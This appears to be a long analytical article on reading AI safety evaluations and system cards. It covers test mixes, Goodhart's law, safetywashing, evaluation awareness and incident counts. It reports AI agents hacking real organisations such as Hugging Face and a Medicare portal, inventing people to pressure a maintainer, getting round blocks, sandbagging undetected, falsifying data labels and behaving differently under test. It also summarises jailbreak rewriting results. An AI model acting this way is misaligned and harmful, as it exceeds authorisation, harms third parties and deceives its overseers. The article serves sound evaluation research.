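### When another model answers

A safeguard can also change which model is being tested. In Anthropic's prompt injection test of Fable 5.1, the company's filters sent most of the coding requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting attack success rate is relevant to customers, who would get the same mixture of models, but it is poor evidence about whether Fable 5.1 itself resists prompt injection.

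*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers met this problem in June 2026 with the previous version, Claude Fable 5. When the filters flagged a request in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the program switched to Opus 4.8 but recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Most testers used the programming interface, where a flagged request was refused and they could either send it to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Some wanted a "pure" measure of Fable 5, while others wanted a "practical" measure of the whole product.

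Suppose a filter intercepts 20 of 100 coding tasks. A new model solves 72 of the remaining 80, and an older model could solve 12 of the 20 intercepted tasks. Testers could correctly report the new model's score as 90% if they leave out the intercepted tasks, 84% if they let the older model answer them, or 72% if they count them as failures. In a safety test, the same filter raises the score because an intercepted request usually counts as a safe response.

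The effect is largest in subjects where the filters trigger often. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went to Opus 4.8. A biology score for Fable 5 with fallback on might largely measure the older model.

Safeguards can also change after a model's card is published. Anthropic published the *Claude Fable 5* card on June 9 and revised it two days later. Its change log records a new description of the safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI systems. Flagged requests would now go to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards. The original safeguard had apparently weakened the model's answers without telling the user. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on AI research in those two days may have unknowingly measured a deliberately weakened model.

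### A new mix of questions

Developers have to replace tests that nearly every model passes. OpenAI introduced its current set of difficult conversations, the Production Benchmarks, because its earlier "Standard" tests had become relatively saturated. Error rates on the new set don't reflect those in ordinary traffic, but OpenAI includes older models' scores so readers can compare models.

The choice of cases may also skew the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. OpenAI built the set around cases that its "existing models" were handling badly. If many of those failures came from Sol, the set puts Sol at a disadvantage because it was partly selected for Sol's mistakes. The comparison is fairer if the failures came from models older than both. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many cases came from each model.

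A new test set can also reverse a trend even if every question in it is sound. In an invented example, a developer tests its old model on a set in which half the requests ask directly for help with something harmful and half are ambiguous, with harm that emerges only from context. It tests its new model on an updated set in which 90% of the requests are direct.

| | Old model, old test | New model, new test |
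|---|---:|---:|
| Direct requests, share of the test | 50% | 90% |
| Direct requests handled safely | 98% | 97% |
| Ambiguous requests, share of the test | 50% | 10% |
| Ambiguous requests handled safely | 80% | 75% |
| Overall safe completion rate | 89.0% | 94.8% |

The new model is worse at both kinds of request, yet its overall rate is 5.8 points higher. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To remove it, we can apply the old mix to the new model's results:

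0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 75% = 86.0%

On the same mix of requests, the new model is 3 points worse. The other 8.8 points of the apparent change arise because the test has fewer ambiguous requests.

A change in the mix of test requests can raise a score without anyone planning it. A team might add thousands of direct requests because they are easy to write, or translate existing ones into languages where the model does well. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose this way when Anthropic began testing in more languages. Reporting results separately for each category gives some protection, and OpenAI reports its tests for under-18 users in six categories. But the mix can also change within a category, for example if a new self-harm test contains more questions that mention suicide openly.

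Changing the mix of requests can just as easily make a model look worse. If the developer in the example had replaced direct requests with ambiguous ones, a real improvement could have looked like a decline. Developers who make their tests harder usually accept that risk, and their lower scores deserve a more generous reading.

### The models in the comparison

The same result can look like an improvement or a setback depending on which older model it is compared with. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports all three comparisons in its summary, but if it had left out Opus 5, the result would have looked like a clear improvement.

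Evaluators sometimes have to choose a comparison model based on what they can access. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, measured how often Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo used GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell from these figures whether the increase came with Astra or with GPT-5.6 Sol.

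Developers also re-run older models. This is usually better than copying their old scores, because graders, policies and questions change and a fresh run gives every model the same test. But an older model's score then changes from one card to the next. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its earlier models, which may differ from the versions it launched. If a September 2026 score for Sol doesn't match the one OpenAI published at Sol's launch, the cause could be the model, the test or chance. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards for this reason. Anthropic generally takes figures for other companies' models from their developers or from public leaderboards, so test conditions may differ between columns of the same table.

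A change in scoring can alter how models rank, even when their answers stay the same. HealthBench is a public test of answers to health questions, and its graders check each answer against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before the adjustment, Terra leads OpenAI's recent models with 58.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 58.4 and Astra with 56.9. After it, Astra leads with 58.3, followed by Sol and Terra with 57.0.

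The length adjustment seems reasonable, because padding an answer doesn't help a patient. OpenAI publishes scores with and without it, along with the average length of each model's answers, so readers who disagree with the adjustment can use the unadjusted scores. Astra leads on both scores on HealthBench Professional, a test for clinicians' work that is harder to saturate.

### Which runs count

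Two sources report very different rates from AISI's tests of whether Astra attacks software outside the scope of a hacking exercise. OpenAI's card gives 60 of 499 samples, or 12.0%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and no completed attacks for GPT-5.5.

Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the difference. Varying definitions of an attack can't fully account for it. The 29.2% covers only completed supply chain attacks, in which the model gets malicious code into software that others rely on. OpenAI's description of the 60 samples seems to cover a wider range of malicious actions. Applied to the same runs, the narrower definition should give the lower rate.

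No whole number of successes out of 499 samples rounds to 29.2%, since 145 gives 29.1% and 146 gives 29.3%. This also suggests that the figure comes from a different set of runs. AISI may have run further tests, used a different selection of scenarios, or averaged the rates of several scenarios. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published its card on September 3, and it published its own account on September 28.

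Both of Astra's rates, 29.2% and 12.0%, support the conclusion that it attacks fairly often in simulations, but mixing sources can distort its comparison with Sol. Astra's 29.2% is almost five times Sol's 6.3%. Someone who compared OpenAI's 12.0% for Astra with the 6.3% for Sol in the news would report that Astra is only about twice as likely to attack.

A reported success rate also depends on whether incomplete runs are counted. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models try to take over. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. Its success rate is therefore 100% of completed runs or 92% of the runs AISI started.

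Leaving out the broken run is sensible, since the fault had nothing to do with the model. It could still bias the result slightly, because a random fault is more likely to hit a long run than a short one, and a struggling model tends to take longer. With one run missing, this hardly matters. The small number of runs matters more, because a model with a true success rate of about 76% would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 11 runs.

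Time limits also affect the number of successes. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of those successes would have become failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, so most of its successful runs might still have finished in time, and the measured gap between the two models would have been much larger. AISI has found more generally that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability.

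Several choices in this test made the models look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary use. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models also started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, by mistake. AISI disclosed all of this and plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one inside the network and one outside. The result is good evidence that the models can solve hard problems inside such a network, but weaker evidence that they could break in from outside.

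### Where the line falls

Many safety claims depend on whether a result is above or below a threshold. In an illustration, Bowen and colleagues set the threshold for dangerous chemical knowledge at 60%, a figure they acknowledged was arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and so fell on the safe side, but with a 50% threshold the same result would have counted as dangerous.

In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, the reported improvement depends on the severity cut-off. OpenAI's summary reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour, meaning level 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4. At levels 1 and 2, OpenAI's monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's, a reduction of only 30%. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials were more common for Astra. It makes sense to lead with the serious cases, which include deleting data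 and switching off monitoring, but a reader who remembers only "half as many" will overestimate how much everyday behaviour improved.

OpenAI also increased the number of categories of misbehaviour it tracks from 6 to 11. That should make the monitoring more complete, so a higher total than in an earlier card wouldn't necessarily indicate worse behaviour.

Risk levels expressed in words are even harder to track over time. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change made the company's own model look worse. No numerical threshold separates the two labels, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence prompted the change or how much more would raise the estimate to "moderate".

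A threshold also means less if a developer can set aside a result that reaches it. When a version of the model scored in the range associated with Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation, Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. It objected that the test had hit its ceiling, which could only happen with a high score, and that the test used simulated people as targets, which would apply equally to a low score. A company that raises the second kind of objection only after a bad result will conclude less often than it should that a model has crossed a threshold.

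### Corrections and missing results

Some new cards contain errors. Two days after releasing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The two names stand for different safeguards, so the labels identified the wrong system. The day after it published its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also updated its account of an outside group's findings to match the group's latest report.

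OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because of a faulty configuration, but the change log doesn't give the old scores, so anyone without a saved copy can't tell how large the error was or whether it had made the model look better. In the same month, OpenAI removed a chart comparing how often its models reason about being graded or monitored, saying this was "to reduce confusion". It also expanded its warning that a test with no failures doesn't prove a model reliable. People who read the card in its first week, when most press coverage appears, saw neither the corrected scores nor the fuller warning.

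Without margins of error, it is hard to tell whether a small difference between two results is due to chance. Astra's rate of leaking data in office tasks was 4.5% with the confirmation policy on and 4.3% without it, although the policy was supposed to reduce such leaks. The difference is probably due to chance, but OpenAI's table has no margins of error to confirm that. OpenAI does give 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks in the same document.

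The most troublesome omission is a test that the developer ran but never mentioned. Suppose a company compares two equally safe models on 20 independent tests and counts any difference that would arise by chance 5% of the time. It has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one. If half of such differences favour the new model, the company has about a 40% chance of getting at least one impressive result to publish. Readers can't correct for this unless they know that the company ran 20 tests.

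Readers know about most of the choices described here only because developers disclosed them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish change logs, name the configurations they tested and warn against some comparisons. A company that published a single percentage and no method would give critics much less to object to, so the number of known problems in a card is a bad measure of its trustworthiness.

### Outside reviews of system cards

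A team of six at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concerns how open and checkable the documents are, and the team didn't test the models.

The reviewers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest capability results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal tools, large amounts of computing power or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. The cards from OpenAI and Google had similar weaknesses. Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with others and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, although it had stopped giving some details about such leaks.

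The reviewers' sharpest criticism was that Anthropic reported worrying results for Mythos 5 quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The model had become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. AISI had also found it about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research it was supposed to help with. The reviewers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

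"Seven times as likely" is itself a reporting choice, because it could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates. Whether a headline is too reassuring is also a matter of judgment, and another team might have read the same pages more favorably. A review of documents also can't detect a test that the developer left out.

The criticism about emphasis applies less to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says in the summary that the model gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, did slightly worse than Opus 5 in the behavioural audit, and was less honest under pressure.

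## Can a safety score rise without the system becoming safer?

A safety score can stop reflecting how safe a system is even if the developer counts every run and uses an excellent grader. This tends to happen once people use the score to decide how to train a model or whether to release it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

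In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the score equals the true quantity plus random error, so picking the highest score also selects for error that raised it. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 1,000 harmful requests each, and every version has a true failure rate of 2%. On average, the lowest measured failure rate will be about 1.3%. If the true rates differ, the version with the best score is probably safer than most of the others, but less safe than its score suggests.

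The extremal variant occurs when a score reaches a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A model that refuses 60% of a mixed set of requests probably refuses more of the harmful ones than a model that refuses 5%. But Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request in RefusalBench, so Opus 4.7's higher refusal rate came almost entirely from refusing harmless requests.

In the causal variant, someone changes the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. OpenAI counts misbehaviour in coding tasks by using a monitor to check the model's written reasoning. If the company trained a model to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of that reasoning, the count would fall but the behaviour would stay the same. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra.

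In the adversarial variant, there is a second party with its own aims. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A government that rewarded low attack success rates might similarly encourage companies to hire weak attackers.

Optimizing a measure can be useless or even harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of the law, and prove that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps between the measure and the goal are relatively common. For example, a developer wastes effort by continuing to optimize for a refusal test on which the model already scores near the maximum, and does harm if the model then starts turning away people who ask what to do about an overdose.

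### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise simply because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first built a capability score from the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it is its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

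These are some of the correlations. A positive number means that more capable models got safer scores.

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
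| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with capabilities is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks have this problem. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. For example, they included QuALITY, a reading test, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI.

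The jailbreak results are more relevant to system cards. Resistance to jailbreaks didn't rise with capability, so attack success rates seem less prone to this problem. But with only 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.1.

Some safety scores partly measure capability because of how they are calculated. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, and lower is better. For right-or-wrong answers given with constant confidence, it equals the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Suppose model A is right 90% of the time with 80% confidence, while model B is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence. A scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and B scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. B's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it gets the worse score because it is less accurate. When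 Ren and colleagues used only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.20.

A high correlation with capability doesn't make a safety score false. Someone who gets fewer false answers is better off whichever part of the training produced the improvement. Ren and colleagues are more concerned with what people infer from the score. If larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers could work on something else. The same growth in capability that reduces misconceptions also adds knowledge useful for weapons, so a better TruthfulQA score doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen. A company can fairly claim that its new model repeats fewer misconceptions, but it needs other evidence to credit its safety work or to call the model safer overall.

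Newer studies confirm parts of this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked the models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Either some of them are poor tests or a concept such as bias has several parts, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

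*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper by independent researchers, found that a safety score's link with capability can depend on how people score the same answers. In R-Judge, for example, a model must spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16.

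F1 also rewards a model that makes no judgement at all. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time gives:

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the cases are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some degree.

A model can also score as safer because it is less capable. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models. A more capable version that was equally willing to help with harmful tasks could score as less safe.

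Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and an early negative correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores disappeared as the sample grew, going from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined towards dangerous behaviour when they act as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. This fits a tentative distinction by Ren and colleagues, that tests of a model's safety knowledge tend to correlate with capability, while tests of its behavioural tendencies often don't.

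### Alarming words

AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used public sets of harmful requests, are full of phrases like "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". People who want help with a crime rarely word their requests that way. A model could learn to refuse requests containing such phrases and score very well on these tests without getting much better at recognising harm.

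Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, rewrote requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the alarming language while trying to keep the harmful aim, and sent both versions to ten models. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate was 3.86% with the original wording and 87.54% with the new one. The HarmBench requests succeeded 10.55% of the time before the rewriting and 79.10% afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on AdvBench rose from 1.93% to 82.61%. Success rates rose similarly on a third set of requests, which had played no part in designing the rewriting.

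The grading deserves some caution, partly because GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses. In a sample of 100 responses, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on whether a response was unsafe. But one label was much more common than the other in that sample, which makes high agreement easier to reach by chance. The criteria also differed between the original and rewritten requests. For a rewritten request, the response had to be usable in practice as well as unsafe, which can only have lowered the figure for rewritten requests. But GPT-5.1 was also given a statement of the original harmful aim when it graded those responses, which may have made it more likely to find harm.

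None of this is likely to explain a rise of 70 or 80 points. It is less clear how much of the rise comes from alarming words, because the rewriting changed more than vocabulary. To find out, someone would have to put the alarming words back into the rewritten requests and change nothing else. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with free datasets.

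AdvBench is also highly repetitive. Golchin and Wetter kept only 207 of its 520 requests after removing near-duplicates. A model that learns to refuse one request about identity theft will probably pass several test items. A margin of error that treats all 520 as independent will therefore be too narrow.

They suspect that developers' private tests rely on similar cues, but their only evidence is indirect. Models that did well on those tests also failed on the rewritten requests. OpenAI takes its main test from real conversations, which should contain fewer stock phrases. Over-refusal tests like XSTest can also reveal this reliance on cues, since a model that reacts to alarming words will refuse harmless requests that contain them.

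### Training close to the test

If a test shows that a model handles conversations about self-harm badly, the developer should train it to do better. OpenAI says its simulated conversations about mental health have helped it make this kind of improvement. But each time a developer uses a test to guide training, the next score on that test becomes weaker evidence of how the model handles conversations the test doesn't include.

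One precaution is to keep some test material out of training. In OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. If Astra had learned to resist only the attackers it trained against, its refusal rate should be lower on that half. High rates on both halves are evidence that its resistance extends to another attacker's style. Readers need to see the two rates separately, because an average of 95% could hide a difference between 99% on the familiar half and 91% on the unfamiliar one.

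Testing with the held-out attacker has limits. OpenAI had instructed its attackers to break GPT models, and the prompts covered the same three kinds of harm, so someone with different goals or methods might still succeed. Nobody adapted the prompts to Astra's answers. A held-out set also loses its value if the developer looks at the results, adjusts the training and runs the same test again. OpenAI's multi-message attackers are a harder check because they respond to the model, were not used to train it and, according to OpenAI, differ considerably from the attackers that were.

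After Astra's training had finished, OpenAI built two tests of whether it respects restrictions, so the model can't have practised on them. In one, a second model blocks an action as unsafe, and the test measures whether the tested model tries to get round the decision. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. In the other, the model meets an obstacle such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

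These results are better evidence of improvement than scores on a familiar test. But the people who produced them knew what they had trained the model to do, and may have thought up situations that resembled the training. OpenAI acknowledges a similar link between its training and its test with planted hacking targets. It created no training tasks to match that test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training.

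### Models that recognise a test

A test measures how a model behaves in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently, and developers now try to measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness.

Evaluators usually check whether a model suspects a test by having another model read its written reasoning and mark any sign of suspicion. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks, it found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the original runs of those tasks, which came from a mixture of models, the rate was 0.76%. In Apollo Research's tests for deception, the rate was up to 50.6% for Astra at the highest reasoning setting. Given this rate and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra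 either way.

OpenAI also checks whether the model acts on its suspicions. It calls reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model "metagaming", and acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result "oversight gaming". OpenAI uses a monitor model to identify these cases from the written reasoning, and notes that the monitor's judgement can't prove cause and effect.

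Another method directly tests how realistic the simulation is. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of coding sessions, one original and one replayed with Astra, and asked which was real. It picked the replay 42.6% of the time. If the replays were indistinguishable from the originals, the expected rate would be 50%, so they were fairly convincing.

A model's written reasoning reveals only some of its awareness of being tested, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor and can do many more tasks with no written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, though this does not show that it tends to do so.

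A simple calculation shows how much unvoiced awareness could matter. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then:

failure rate when unaware = reported failure rate ÷ (1 − share of runs with awareness)

If the reported rate is 1% and the model is aware in 41% of runs, the rate when it is unaware is 1.7%. If it is actually aware in 95% of runs but mentions this in only 41%, the rate when it is unaware is 20%. When OpenAI excluded the replayed tasks where either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Voiced awareness is therefore an unlikely explanation for Astra's better result, but this test can't rule out unvoiced awareness.

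Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. If Astra attacked outside targets in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise only when it correctly believed they were fake, the attacks would reveal less about how it behaves in the real world. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking actions outside their assignment. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake may therefore still attack real ones.

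The calculation is also uninformative when a test finds no failures, because zero divided by any share is still zero. On September 9, six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Apollo found that in a simulated research task, Astra falsified none of its data labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. If the true rate were above about 0.015%, zero falsifications would be unlikely. In 10,000 ordinary runs of the task, Astra falsified labels 17 times, or 0.17%, about eleven times that limit.

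### Test-aware models and tuned developers

A model may do well in tests and badly in use because the developer has tuned it to the test or because it behaves differently under test. Either can happen without bad intent from the developer. A tuned model may behave consistently but has learned to handle only a narrow set of cases, while a test-aware model may be able to handle every case but do so only when its input looks like a test.

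Different checks reveal the two problems, as these invented failure rates show:

| Conditions | Model tuned to the test | Model that recognises tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar prompts in a test environment | 1% | 1% |
| New prompts in the same environment | 10% | 1% |
| New prompts in what looks like real work | 10% | 10% |

Testers can catch a model that was tuned to known test prompts by using new or secret ones. To catch a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test, they also need a convincing scenario, which is much easier to create for coding than for, say, a terrorist plot.

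OpenAI tested Astra both on new cases, in tests built after training, and on replayed coding tasks that started from real work. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, which makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to tuning or to test awareness. The replays still differ from real use because another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI treats them as a sign of risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for its customers.

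## What does a count of incidents show?

When people count what goes wrong in real use, they don't have to ask whether a test was realistic. But they can only count the events they find. A published count leaves out every event that nobody noticed, that someone decided wasn't an incident, or that the company kept to itself. On average:

reported count = events × share detected × share of those classed as incidents × share of those reported

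The table follows an invented company over three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful events | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Share detected | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those classed as incidents | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reported count | 20 | 40 | 20 |

In year 2, harmful events fell by half, but the reported count doubled because better monitoring caught four times as large a share of them. In year 3, harmful events doubled, but the count halved because the company adopted a narrower definition of an incident. Someone who saw only the bottom row would think harmful events rose in year 2 and fell in year 3.

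The formula leaves out false alarms, which depend on the grader. It also treats all events alike, although a deleted database is much easier to notice than a quietly falsified result.

Developers can plant known examples to estimate what share of incidents a monitor detects. OpenAI uses synthetic cases to check the monitor that looks for misbehaviour by its coding agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). If a monitor catches 60 of 100 planted cases and then correctly flags 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones in total. That estimate is too low if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the planted kind.

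### How incidents come to light

On July 28, 2026, AISI staff noticed data leaving their research systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Agents in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations since July 25, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

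AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise, so it learned of this from a general security alert. An agent that did the same things without Tor might have gone unnoticed for much longer. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it finds any, its count for earlier months will rise, even though the number of incidents that occurred in those months is the same.

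OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI also searched old records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found an earlier case in Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. An agent researching medical spending had hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

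The break-in happened on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI had documented it by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard on September 19. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least 29 more to tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

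Other developers have had similar delays. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred in a test in May.

These lags make recent months look better than they were. A count of OpenAI's June incidents made at the end of July would have missed the Medicare case. Epidemiologists have the same problem with the latest week of an outbreak and correct for it by estimating how many cases are still unreported. That works when delays follow a regular pattern, which is hard to establish from a handful of AI incidents.

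A new disclosure policy can also change the count. A ministerial aide's email from September, quoted by Information Age, cited news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. A company that meets such deadlines will report more incidents than one that waits for a complete account, even if both companies' agents behave the same way.

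### One incident or nineteen?

The same events can also give very different totals depending on the unit. These are the possible counts for AISI's exercise:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---:|
| Declared security incidents | 1 |
| Models involved | 2 of 7 |
| Runs with unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentions the 19 actions near its beginning. AISI warns that the actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one agent's sustained effort.

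Models took unsanctioned action in 8% of runs overall, but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 combined runs.

Even the 21% is an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI points out that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed.

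The Hugging Face break-in is one incident if each attack is counted once. METR, a non-profit that studies AI agents, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so counting misbehaving agents instead would give about 700.

In the Medicare case, people disagree about how many systems to count. Bot Mutiny's headline finding is that the agent reached four Australian government systems. Officials quoted in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* said that at three of them the agent's access was authorised and limited to public information, which leaves one breach. But Information Age reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which would add to a count of attempts.

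The right unit for counting incidents depends on the question. An investigator needs to know how many separate attacks there were, while someone estimating how often a model misbehaves needs the number of runs. A company that switches units between reports can make incidents appear to rise or fall regardless of the real trend.

### What the law counts

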